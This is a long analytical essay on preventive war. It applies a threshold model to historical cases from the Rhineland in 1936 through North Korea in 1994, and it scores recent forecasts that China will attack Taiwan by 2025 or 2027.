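Better intelligence makes mistaken wars less likely, and past a certain point it prevents them altogether. Below that point, better intelligence also leads the rival to arm slightly more often, because a report that finds no sign of arming is more reassuring, which gives the rival more room to cheat.

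When the government attacks without evidence, it is wrong 70 per cent of the time. If war removed only half the threat, the threshold would be 60 per cent, and only 40 per cent of these attacks would be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro draw the same odd conclusion that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to wage it on rivals that are not arming. A government will act on weaker suspicions if it trusts its army to remove the whole threat, or if it expects to lose little in the war. If it puts C at 10, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and 90 per cent of its attacks without evidence will be mistaken.

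That describes part of what happened in 2003, when American leaders expected a quick and inexpensive victory. But the model fits Iraq less well in other ways. Debs and Monteiro argued against the common view that misperception caused the war, yet American analysts reported a programme that did not exist, rather than reporting that they had found nothing and could not be sure. That mistake cannot happen in the version of the model above.

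The inspections are a bigger problem. Suppose the government had put the chance of a hidden programme at 35 per cent, and the chance that inspectors would find a real one at 70 per cent. When they found nothing, it should have cut its estimate to 14 per cent, well below the 30 per cent threshold. A rational government might have threatened war to get the inspectors in, but it would then have taken their findings into account.

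The model also suggests that a state with nothing to hide should prove it. This was hard for Saddam, because any evidence that convinced Washington he was weak might also have convinced Tehran.

### Israel in 1956 and 1967

Choosing only wars that failed makes preventive war look foolish. Japan's attack on Russia in 1904, which had a preventive motive, ended in a Japanese victory, and some of the men who planned Pearl Harbor hoped to repeat it. A fair count would include every preventive war, as well as the windows that leaders let close without attacking, which Lebow has studied. Without such a count, the best check is to examine the cases that an advocate of preventive war would choose.

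Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 because its leaders expected Egypt to attack once the Egyptian army had absorbed its new Czechoslovak weapons. *Democracy and Preventive War* (Levy and Gochal, 2001) uses the war as its case study. The arms deal was real, but Egypt's intentions were less clear. Israel may also have helped to create the threat. *Why Did the Drums of War Beat?*, a talk published by The Jerusalem Fund, which advocates for Palestinians, traces Egypt's decision to rearm to an Israeli raid on Egyptian headquarters in Gaza in 1955. *The Domestic Sources of Israel's Decision to Launch the 1956 Sinai Campaign* (2015) argues that an economic crisis and the interests of politicians and the army mattered as much as any outside danger.

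Israel attacked on 29 October, and Britain and France joined in two days later (Golani 2010, *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*). Israel conquered the Sinai Peninsula within days and lost about 200 soldiers. But the attack had surprised the Eisenhower administration, according to *A Surprise Out of Zion?* (Bass 2015), and the Americans insisted on a full withdrawal. In February 1957 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles threatened sanctions through the UN (The Washington Institute).

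Israel still gained a UN force in Sinai, access for its ships to the Strait of Tiran, and a border that stayed fairly quiet for ten years. The Soviet Union soon replaced Egypt's lost weapons, so the calm probably owed more to the UN force than to any lasting damage to the Egyptian army. Quillette (2026) counts 1956 among three wars that Israel planned in order to rearrange the region, all of which turned out very differently from what the planners expected. The war partly succeeded in gaining time, and it shows that preventive war can leave the attacker somewhat better off.

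The 1967 war was a much clearer victory for Israel. In May, Egypt sent its army into Sinai, expelled the UN force and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June, Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground, and within six days it had defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria. But the attack was closer to pre-emptive than preventive, because Israel was responding to troops already on its border. Quillette describes the war as one Israel did not seek. It is therefore weak support for attacking a rival over what it might do in five years.

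Israel's victory in 1967 did not remove the threat from Egypt, which fought a war of attrition along the Suez Canal in 1969–70 and attacked again in October 1973. The two countries made peace in 1979, when Israel agreed to give back the Sinai. Capturing that land in 1967 did eventually improve Israel's position, because it gave Israel something to trade for peace, but only after two more wars.

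## Predicted windows that closed without war

Historians write more about wars that leaders started because they expected to grow weaker than about windows that closed without war, but a government deciding whether to strike needs to know about both. Lebow asked whether states use such windows in *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984). Germany did not go to war in 1905, when Russia was almost helpless. The United States did not attack when it alone had the atomic bomb, or when China was about to get one.

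A feared disaster can fail to happen for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same case. Its absence alone therefore doesn't show that the people who urged action were wrong.

| Why nothing happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The forecast was wrong | The rival had no plan to attack, or its weapons were weaker than people feared |
| Deterrence worked | The rival wanted to act, but its leaders feared retaliation |
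| Rearmament worked | The danger fell once the new weapons arrived, and not before |
| Luck | An accident or one person's decision could easily have led to war |

Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, calls this writing "the history that never happened" and admits that historians' caution about it disappoints policymakers who want lessons. The best evidence often comes from the years before rearmament takes effect. If a state was as exposed as the warnings claimed and its rival still did not attack during those years, the new weapons cannot explain the rival's restraint.

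### The American lead over the Soviet Union, 1945–54

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949, and it kept a large lead for years afterwards. In June 1950 it had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could carry them to Soviet targets. Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way missions.

Several prominent people wanted to use this advantage before it disappeared. In October 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, said the West should "bring matters to a head" with Moscow while the Soviets still had no bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviets with war unless they accepted international control of atomic energy. In August 1950 the US navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned his speech. Days later the head of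 the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to. The air force suspended him, and President Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

These public statements probably understate how many officials agreed. According to Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread among American planners after 1945, but leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first.

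The best-known deadline came from NSC-68, a policy paper that a State Department team under Paul Nitze completed in April 1950. It predicted that by mid-1954 the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs, enough to do the United States serious damage in a surprise attack. Officials came to call 1954 the year of maximum danger. Nitze's team considered preventive war and rejected it, partly because the team did not expect it to force the Soviet Union to surrender and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant.

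Military studies supported them on the second point. A committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, examined a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. According to Holloway, it concluded in May 1949 that the attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. The committee expected about 2.7 million deaths but thought the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe.

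In the threshold calculation, this means that e, the share of the risk that a strike would remove, was small, and f, the chance that it would bring on the disaster, was close to 1. If e was 0.3 and f was 0.9, a strike would have been justified only if the Americans were at least 75 per cent sure that the Soviet Union would otherwise start the war, however high the stakes.

The balance became more favourable to the United States as its arsenal grew. Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"*, a study of 1949 to 1954, argues that officials worried constantly about losing their lead, and that many more of them took preventive war seriously than historians had assumed. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States might deliberately bring on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. Eisenhower, who had raised a similar question the year before, rejected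 the idea. He asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. By the end of the year his administration's basic security policy ruled out preventive war.

No Soviet attack came in 1954. Later estimates put the Soviet stockpile at about 150 bombs that year, so Nitze's team had made a reasonable forecast of Soviet strength. Their warning about an attack is harder to assess, because it assumed that the United States would not improve its defences, and American military spending more than tripled between 1950 and 1953. When a government acts on a warning like this, the absence of an attack doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

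However, the Soviet Union did not attack Western armies in Europe in 1950 and 1951, when they were weak and most of the new forces were not ready. As far as historians can tell from the Soviet archives, Stalin had no plan to start a general war. That suggests the Americans misjudged Soviet intentions, but the atomic bombs they already had may also have deterred him. During the Korean War he sent Soviet pilots to fight American ones and tried to hide it, which suggests he feared a direct war with the United States.

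Letting the window close still had harmful consequences. Having the bomb may have made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, and Americans have been exposed to Soviet or Russian nuclear weapons ever since. But advocates of war had no plan that would have removed the danger without first losing much of Europe.

### China's first bomb, 1963–64

In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified documents to show how far President John F. Kennedy and his advisers went in considering an attack on China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that it would be "intolerable". The arms control director later recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous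 airplane" could take out the Chinese facilities.

Kennedy hoped the Soviet Union would help. In July he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and argued that having the bomb would make China "more restrained".

American officers had already looked at options ranging from propaganda to a small nuclear weapon. Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, judged it "unrealistic" to use overt force to make China sign a test ban, because China might not keep the agreement and because a unilateral attack could lead to retaliation and escalation. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed sending in commandos. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men to the nuclear site at Baotou without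 being shot down. He didn't want another operation based on hope, like the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

Burr and Richelson point out that all this began before anyone had made a thorough study of what China would do with a bomb. Kennedy had in effect assumed forecast 2, that the rival would use its strength. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, completed such a study in October 1963. He argued that China wanted a bomb mainly to deter an attack on itself, and that America's much greater power would keep it cautious. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes him as expecting military problems "much like those we face now", including minor border wars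 and Chinese support for revolutions.

We can compare the forecasts that officials made with what followed:

| Forecaster | Expected result of a Chinese bomb | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1961 | Other countries might build bombs too | India tested a device in 1974 |
| Kennedy, 1963 | An intolerable upset in world politics | No such upset, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972 |
| Intelligence estimate, July 1963 | No general policy of aggression, but a more assertive China | Mostly right about the lack of general aggression |
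| Robert Johnson, 1963 | A cautious China seeking political influence | Mostly right |
| US Navy, 1965 | Missiles on Chinese submarines within a few years | No test launch from a submarine until the early 1980s |

The navy's forecast came with its own proposal for preventive action, which was to sink the first Chinese missile submarine on its maiden voyage.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson finished a second study, on whether to attack China's nuclear programme. He thought destroying it would help by removing an immediate reason for India, and possibly Japan, to build a bomb. But he thought an attack would gain only four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that Johnson had given too little weight to stopping the spread of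 nuclear weapons. He added that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China.

Johnson also warned, correctly, that the Americans might not know where all the targets were. China's first bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but Baotou had no such reactor. The Lanzhou plant had been producing enriched uranium since January 1964, although Johnson thought it might never be finished. A raid in April 1964 that destroyed Baotou but left Lanzhou alone would probably not have stopped the test.

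On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked, unilateral attack, and he agreed. They kept the options of bombing the nuclear sites if war broke out for another reason and of acting jointly with the Soviet Union. Ten days later, the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had "no importance". The president was also running for election as the peace candidate and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. The Diplomat credits Robert Johnson's work with preventing a nuclear war, but Burr and Richelson cannot tell whether the president read the summary of it that reached his desk.

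China tested its bomb on 16 October and promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. Their case is strong on China's conduct. Before it had the bomb, China fought the United States in Korea, shelled islands held by Taiwan and went to war with India. Afterwards it fought the Soviet Union along their shared border in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979. This record gives little sign that the bomb made China more aggressive.

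American power may have helped deter China, as Robert Johnson expected, so deterrence and a mistaken White House forecast could both be part of the explanation. The fear that other countries would build bombs too was better founded. The Chinese bomb was one of India's reasons for seeking its own, and China later helped Pakistan build one. An attack that set China back five years might have delayed the Indian and Pakistani bombs, but it would also have shown China's neighbours what can happen to a country without a bomb.

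### The Soviet threat against China, 1969

Five years later, the Soviet Union was considering an attack. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, but it had few ways of delivering one. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if his country attacked China's nuclear sites. According to Burr and Richelson, Nixon learned that the Soviets were far more worried about a nuclear China than he was.

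The Soviets did not attack, and Burr and Richelson leave open whether they ever meant to. Records showing that Soviet leaders ordered preparations for a strike, then held back because they feared a long war, would be evidence that deterrence worked. If the leaders never ordered such preparations, the threat was probably a bluff to get China to negotiate. The threat may have worked, since the two governments began border talks in October.

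But that same month Chinese leaders left Beijing because they feared a surprise attack, and their forces went on alert. A false alarm then might have started the war that both sides were trying to avoid.

### The "window of vulnerability", 1978–83

By the late 1970s some Americans believed that the Soviet Union had a window of opportunity against them. Nitze, who had led the work on NSC-68, was again among the most prominent. TIME's *Closing a Window, Slowly* attributed the fear of a first strike on America's land-based missiles to the increasing size and accuracy of Soviet missiles. Most warnings put the danger in the early to mid-1980s.

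Nitze worried that the Soviet Union could use part of its force to destroy about 1,000 American missiles in their silos. The president would still have missiles on submarines, but they were not accurate enough to destroy the remaining Soviet silos. He could use them against Soviet cities, knowing that the Soviets would then destroy American ones, or he could give in. Soviet leaders who expected him to give in might attack, or become bolder in a crisis.

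The people who gave this warning wanted rearmament, not a preventive attack. Above all they wanted the MX, a large new missile. The Carter administration planned to move 200 of them among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviets could not tell which shelters to hit. Reagan cancelled the shelters but could not get Congress to accept a replacement, so in January 1983 he asked a commission under General Brent Scowcroft to find a solution. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) held 28 full meetings and talked to more than 200 technical experts. It then recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Soviet missiles could supposedly destroy silos of that kind.

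Sojourners soon wrote that the window had joined the missile gap of 1960 in "the museum of great nuclear hoaxes". The New Leader's *The Politics of Saving the MX* called the commission's findings "far from compelling" and little more than a formula for getting the missile through Congress.

The commission argued that the Soviets could not surprise the bombers and the silos in the same attack. Missiles fired from submarines close to the American coast could hit bomber bases within about 15 minutes but were not accurate enough to destroy silos. The missiles that could destroy silos took about 30 minutes to arrive from Soviet territory. If the Soviets launched everything together, the bomber bases would be hit first, and the president would have about 15 minutes to fire the land-based missiles. If they timed everything to land together, the bombers would have about 30 minutes to take off. American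 submarines at sea would survive either way. The Soviets therefore did not have a good opportunity to attack just because the silos were vulnerable.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), by contrast, considers the commission's report still relevant. It argues that falling behind a rival's nuclear modernisation leads to instability, and that deterrence depends on understanding the particular opponent. The second point is good, but those who warned about the window reasoned mostly from counts of missiles and silos, and said little about why Soviet leaders would risk their country on a plan that required hundreds of untested launches to succeed.

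The new MX missile cannot be the reason no attack came, because the first ones did not enter service until late 1986, after the most dangerous years were supposed to have passed. Zwart (2012) notes that the programme eventually shrank to 50 missiles in existing silos. Pavel Podvig later used Soviet documents to argue that Soviet missiles of the time were too inaccurate to destroy most of the American silos, which suggests that the forecast was wrong about the weapons. American submarines and bombers may well have deterred the Soviets too, but they were already in service when people began warning of the window.

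### North Korea in 1994

North Korea gives advocates of preventive action more support than any other case that ended without war. In spring 1994 it unloaded reactor fuel that contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs. Scowcroft and another former official, Arnold Kanter, publicly urged the United States to bomb the plant that could extract the plutonium unless inspectors could make sure that no extraction took place. The defence secretary, William Perry, had a plan for such a strike and believed it would destroy the target, but thought it might start a war. American commanders estimated that the first 90 days of a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops.

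Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and his talks led to an agreement in October that froze the plutonium programme. The agreement collapsed in 2002, partly over North Korea's uranium enrichment. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and now has dozens.

The advocates of a strike were right that North Korea would get the bomb if nobody stopped it, and that it would become harder to stop. Forecast 2 has so far held up less well. North Korea has not invaded the South or used a nuclear weapon, although in 2010 it shelled a South Korean island and, according to an international inquiry, torpedoed a warship. The two attacks killed 50 people. Deterrence is a more likely explanation for the absence of an invasion than North Korean goodwill, because American and South Korean forces had already deterred one for decades before 1994.

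The freeze gained eight years without a war, twice the shorter delay that Robert Johnson estimated for bombing China. American governments failed to reach a lasting settlement in that time.

### The missed window of the 1930s

People who favour preventive action are more likely to mention Hitler than Mao. According to The American Conservative, writers such as William Kristol and Max Boot draw the lesson from the 1930s that a country must deal with threats early, by force if necessary. The opportunity people cite most often is March 1936, when German troops marched into the Rhineland, a border region Germany had agreed to keep free of troops. A few French ministers favoured a military response, but Britain would not support one. Hitler reportedly said later that his troops would have had to withdraw if the French had marched in.

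All four forecasts look right in hindsight. Germany was overtaking its neighbours, Hitler meant to use its strength, a French advance might have humiliated him, and stopping him later took almost six years of war. It is harder to work out what the British and French could have known and done at the time.

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent a war. On this account, the leaders believed that the military balance had already moved in Germany's favour by 1936, but that British rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade. They rejected forecast 4 because they thought fighting later would be easier. Cadogan's doubts in 1938 about Hitler's aims suggest that not every official was so certain. *When states appease* (2014) gives more weight to domestic politics, arguing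 that Neville Chamberlain used appeasement to reduce the danger from Germany while spending money on his party's priorities at home.

Waiting helped Britain in the air. By 1940 it had the radar and modern fighters that saved it from invasion. But Germany had also used the time to take over Czechoslovakia's tanks and arms factories without a fight, and it defeated France in six weeks.

The leaders also misjudged the military balance in 1936. French intelligence reported nearly 300,000 German troops in the Rhineland because it counted party militias and police as soldiers. The army had sent only a small fraction of that number. According to a HistoryNet review, the historian Joseph Maiolo finds that bad intelligence led Hitler's opponents to overestimate his whole military build-up. The inflated estimates made Germany look too strong to challenge, although such estimates usually strengthen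 the case for preventive action.

In Levy's summary, Scott Silverstone argues that British leaders also held back because they feared that force would not solve their security problem and would leave Europe with an unstable order that people saw as illegitimate. A recent example was France's occupation of the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, in 1923 to make Germany pay war reparations. The occupation angered the Germans and the British, and France withdrew two years later having gained little. A march into the Rhineland might have brought Hitler down, or it might have given him a popular grievance and a reason to rearm faster.

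Britain and France also had a legal argument that most advocates of preventive action lack. The Treaty of Versailles defined the presence of German troops in the Rhineland as a hostile act, so forcing them out would have enforced the treaty. A government that cites 1936 as a precedent should be able to point to something its rival has done, as Walzer's test also requires.

A government considering preventive action should remember that people have compared many rivals to Hitler. In 1963 the American columnist Stewart Alsop wrote about the "madness of Mao Tse-tung" and called destroying China's nuclear sites a "technically easy problem". He was wrong about how easy it would be, and China's later conduct gave little support to his fears.

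### Counting the near misses

The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous* suggests that the last real threat of nuclear war was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that fear of nuclear weapons has grown out of proportion to the danger. The predicted windows that closed without war appear to support this view, but several of them came close to war.

During the Cuban crisis, by some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine under pressure from American destroyers wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. In November 1979, during the supposed window of vulnerability, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into the system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. A study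 by Chatham House, a British policy institute, lists 13 occasions since 1962 when somebody nearly used a nuclear weapon.

If each of the five cases from 1945 to 1994 had carried a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic war, there would still have been a 59 per cent chance that all five would pass without one. Their peaceful outcomes are therefore weak evidence that waiting was safe.

Striking would not necessarily have been safer. During a false alarm, an officer has to decide whether the other side would attack without warning. Petrov thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He might have found the alarm easier to believe if Matthews's call for war had become American policy.

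Advocates of preventive action can answer that a rival without nuclear weapons cannot launch them by mistake. Suppose a nuclear-armed rival creates a 0.5 per cent chance of nuclear war each year. The risk over 40 years is about 18 per cent, which would be a strong argument for a strike that permanently removed the weapons. But a strike that delayed them by five years, the longest delay Robert Johnson expected in China's case, would reduce the 40-year risk only to about 16 per cent. If the strike itself had more than a 2.5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, it would increase the overall risk.

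## Forecasts that China will attack Taiwan by a given year

Taiwan governs itself, but China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. Since 2021, American military officers and officials have said that China might do so by a particular year. They were warning of a window of vulnerability, a period when China might be strong enough to take Taiwan before the United States and its allies were ready to stop it. A forecast with a date can be checked against events only if it is clear what the forecaster predicted.

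### How a date for being ready became a date for attacking

On 9 March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Senator Dan Sullivan listed recent Chinese actions, from Hong Kong to the Indian border, and asked how they affected Davidson's timeline for a conflict over Taiwan. According to the committee's transcript, Davidson called Taiwan one of China's ambitions and said "the threat is manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years".

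He gave no probability and did not say that China would invade. A threat could become "manifest" when China was able to invade, was visibly preparing to, or landed troops. His six years end on 9 March 2027, though people who repeat the forecast usually mean any time in 2027. A few days before making the forecast, he warned that the United States had only about five years to deter China. According to the headline of the Washington Examiner's *Pacific commander warns China could move to take Taiwan* (2021), the danger depended on America failing to strengthen its deterrence.

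The day after the testimony, Inquirer dropped that condition in its headline, *Top US commander fears Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2027* (2021). General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tried to correct this impression at a hearing later in 2021. According to Domino Theory's *Is China Invading Taiwan in 2027*, he said China was planning to be able to invade by 2027, but its intentions were uncertain and could change quickly.

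In February 2023, CIA director William Burns said that President Xi Jinping had told the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027. He added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 "or any other year as well" (quoted in Defense News, *How DC became obsessed with a potential 2027 Chinese invasion of Taiwan*, 2024). Thompson (2026) reports that many policymakers still treated 2027 as a firm deadline, and that Congress allocated billions of dollars more for defence in East Asia.

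Later reports have confused the two statements. Taipei Times (2025) credited Davidson with revealing Xi's order in 2021, although it was Burns who described the order, two years later. In December 2025, according to Small Wars Journal, the Pentagon reported that China expected to be able to win a war over Taiwan by late 2027. Three months later, The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) described this as a projection that Beijing wanted to take the island by force as early as 2027.

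A repeated forecast can also be mistaken for independent confirmation. In March 2025 Taiwan named 2027 for the first time as the year of a possible invasion, and The Washington Times (2025) called the statement an echo of American warnings. Unless Taiwan had its own evidence for the year, its statement should not count as a second forecast.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70 per cent chance that China's forces will be ready to attack Taiwan by the end of 2027 and, if they are, a 10 per cent chance that its leaders will order an attack within a year of their becoming ready. The chance of both is 7 per cent. An official who mistakes the readiness estimate for a forecast of war will think the danger is ten times as great as it is.

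### A general's guess about 2025

General Mike Minihan, who ran the US Air Force's transport and refuelling aircraft as head of Air Mobility Command, forecast a war with China. In a memo dated 1 February 2023, he told his commanders, "My gut tells me we will fight in 2025." The Pentagon formally distanced itself from his comments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Distances Itself from Minihan Memo Suggesting Possible War with China*.

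Minihan's reasons, quoted in The Day's *U.S. general*, were that Xi had secured a third term and appointed his "war council" in 2022, that Taiwan's presidential election in 2024 would give Xi a reason to attack, and that America's election that year would distract the United States. Xi stayed in power and both elections took place, but 2025 passed without a war. Minihan listed circumstances that might make an attack attractive but said little about how often leaders in such circumstances attack.

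He later told Defense One (2023) that readiness had to create urgency, and pointed out that the memo began with "I hope I am wrong." An early date may well make a unit train harder, but a date that a commander chooses to motivate his troops is not evidence about China's plans. Officials shouldn't treat it as evidence when they decide on policy.

### What American officials now say about 2027

In their annual threat assessment, published on 18 March 2026, the US intelligence agencies said that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027". Focus Taiwan reports that the agencies also found no fixed timeline for unification, though China publicly insists on achieving it by 2049. The agencies believed Chinese officials knew that an amphibious invasion would be extremely difficult and could easily fail. The assessment contradicts a widespread interpretation of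 Burns's statement, as Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Intelligence*, but it does not contradict what Burns said.

The public version did not explain how the agencies had reached this view. It also appeared while President Trump was taking a friendlier tone towards China, and Cold War estimates of the Soviet arsenal had tended to match the sitting president's views. These are reasons to ask for the evidence, but not to assume the finding is wrong. Kowalewski (2026) thought the finding unsurprising in *Washington's China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment*, since China has long said it would prefer to get Taiwan peacefully.

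A finding about invasion also does not settle whether China will attack in other ways. The Pentagon's list of Chinese options included missile strikes and possibly a blockade. The National Interest (2026) criticised the assessment for hedging on which Taiwan crisis was most likely.

By October 2026, two current US officials, a former one and another person familiar with the government's thinking considered a Chinese invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. Reuters interviewed them for The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Xi's anti-corruption campaign had delayed military preparations and left only two active members, including Xi, on the seven-seat commission that runs the armed forces. Beijing also wanted to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election would produce a friendlier government.

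Xi has not withdrawn his goal of being ready by 2027, and analysts disagree about how close his forces are to meeting it. In *Latest Pentagon Report*, Erickson (2026) emphasises that the Pentagon found continued progress despite the purges. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, said on 27 October that his forces were still working towards 2027. According to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026), he was treating 2027 as a deadline for American preparations rather than a forecast of war.

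The officials who spoke to Reuters thought the danger could grow in 2028 if Taiwan's governing party, which stresses the island's separate identity, won again. Most of them thought Beijing might also wait for the result of the American presidential election. Minihan had reasoned from the 2024 elections in both places. The new forecast is better because it depends on a specific election result in Taiwan, but it still needs a probability. Without one, someone could make the same argument about 2032 if China doesn't attack in 2028.

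### The theory that China will attack because it is slowing down

Davidson and Minihan offered dates without much theory. Michael Beckley, who proposed the net-resources measure of power, and the historian Hal Brands argue in *Danger Zone* (2022) that there is reason to expect trouble soon because China is a "peaking power", a country that has risen fast and now sees its prospects getting worse.

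According to this argument, rapid growth leads a country's people to expect more wealth and its leaders to expect more influence, while its new strength alarms other states. When growth slows, companies want protected markets and raw materials abroad, and the government helps them with loans, pressure and sometimes troops. Leaders suppress dissent and appeal to nationalism as rivals form alliances against the country. The leaders still have the forces they built during the boom, but they no longer expect their position to improve, so they may take risks they would once have put off.

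Brands and Beckley think China has reached this point because of its slowing economy, ageing population and hostile neighbours. They expect the danger to be greatest in the 2020s because China's military modernisation is already well advanced and much of the American and Taiwanese response will not arrive until the 2030s. They recommend arming Taiwan quickly and limiting China's access to advanced technology.

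Beckley tests the idea in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023) by looking at great powers since the late nineteenth century whose rapid growth gave way to a long, severe slowdown. He finds that they tended to become more repressive at home and more expansionist abroad. The United States went through a depression in the 1890s, then fought Spain and took the Philippines. Russia was pushing into Manchuria when its growth faltered around 1900, and it seized Crimea in 2014 after another boom ended.

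These examples suggest that a slowing power will become more assertive, but they are weaker evidence that it will start a great-power war. France also slowed in the 1970s, and Brands and Beckley count its military interventions in Africa as expansion. A similar response from China might mean more pressure on its neighbours, which is much less extreme than attacking an island that the United States might defend.

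These forecasts rely heavily on Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 as examples of great-power war. Japan fits the theory that an economic slowdown can push a rising power into war fairly well, because its economy had slowed sharply in the 1920s, but Germany fits badly because its economy was still gaining on its rivals. In both cases the leaders also faced a military deadline, which Fearon's commitment problem can explain without any economic slowdown.

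Some critics doubt that China has peaked, or that its leaders think so. Oriana Skylar Mastro and Derek Scissors argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that China's relative military power was still growing, so Beijing had reason to wait for better odds. Evan Medeiros, in *The Delusion of Peak China* (2024), argues that Chinese leaders do not believe their country's rise is over. The theory depends on what leaders expect, whatever China's GDP turns out to be.

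Taylor Fravel's *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) raises doubts about the domestic part of the mechanism. Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes involving China since 1949. China had offered compromises in 17 of them, often when its leaders were insecure at home and needed their neighbours' help. However, it has never compromised over Taiwan, so his finding is less reassuring there.

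Power transition theory, by contrast, predicts danger if China keeps rising until it is as powerful as the United States. An advocate of urgent action can therefore cite Organski if China grows quickly and Beckley if it stalls. Either theory could be right, but someone who can choose between them afterwards can explain a war after almost any trend, and can warn of one whatever the latest growth figures are. To make a real forecast, the advocate has to choose a theory in advance, say what growth rate counts as rising or stalling, and name a result that would show the choice was wrong.

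### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Precise enough to fail? | Has its date passed? | Policy it supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021: the threat is "manifest" within six years | No, because "manifest" has several meanings | Not until 9 March 2027 | More American forces and spending in the Pacific |
| Minihan, 2023: "we will fight in 2025" | Yes | Yes, and it was wrong | Urgent training in his command |
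| Burns, 2023: Xi wants his forces ready by 2027 | Only with access to Xi's orders | Not until the end of 2027 | Preparation, though many in Washington read it as a deadline |
| Brands and Beckley, 2022: the danger is greatest in the 2020s | No, without a probability | Not until the end of the decade | Arming Taiwan quickly and restricting technology |
| Threat assessment, 2026: no current plan to invade in 2027 | Only partly, because plans can change | Not until the end of 2027 | None in particular |

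Minihan's forecast failed, but it was one officer's guess, and its failure is weak evidence about the others. Peace through 2027 would also be weak evidence about how great the danger had been. Six years without an attack would have been 83 per cent likely if the chance of one had been 3 per cent a year since Davidson spoke, and 97 per cent likely if it had been 0.5 per cent a year. But an attack would be strong evidence against the claim that the danger was negligible.

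Critics have also questioned the forecasters' motives. Beijing accused Davidson of exaggerating the threat to inflate American defence spending, according to the Taipei Times (2021). The Stimson Center (2025) makes a similar charge against politicians, defence leaders and commentators with ties to the arms industry. Minutes before he gave his six-year estimate, Davidson backed full funding for a $4.6 billion programme to strengthen American forces in the region. His interest in that money is a reason to check his evidence, but an officer who sincerely expected an attack would have asked for it too.

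None of these forecasters was calling for an attack on China, and measures to defend Taiwan can be justified with much less certainty than a preventive strike. If L is 100, and arming Taiwan costs 1 and removes 30 per cent of the risk, the threshold probability is about 3 per cent. The 7 per cent chance in the earlier example would be enough to justify arming Taiwan, but far below the 25 per cent needed for the export ban. A government can therefore have a good case for helping Taiwan defend itself without believing that war will come by 2027.

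### Did the warnings help to prevent an attack?

Davidson now hopes that he was wrong. In Altman (2026), in *'Davidson Window' Admiral Hopes He Was Wrong*, he says that if there is no war, the measures he and others recommended will have worked. American missiles are now deployed in the Philippines, Japan has doubled its defence spending to 2 per cent of GDP, and Taiwan has lengthened conscription. (Davidson has since joined the board of a defence contractor.)

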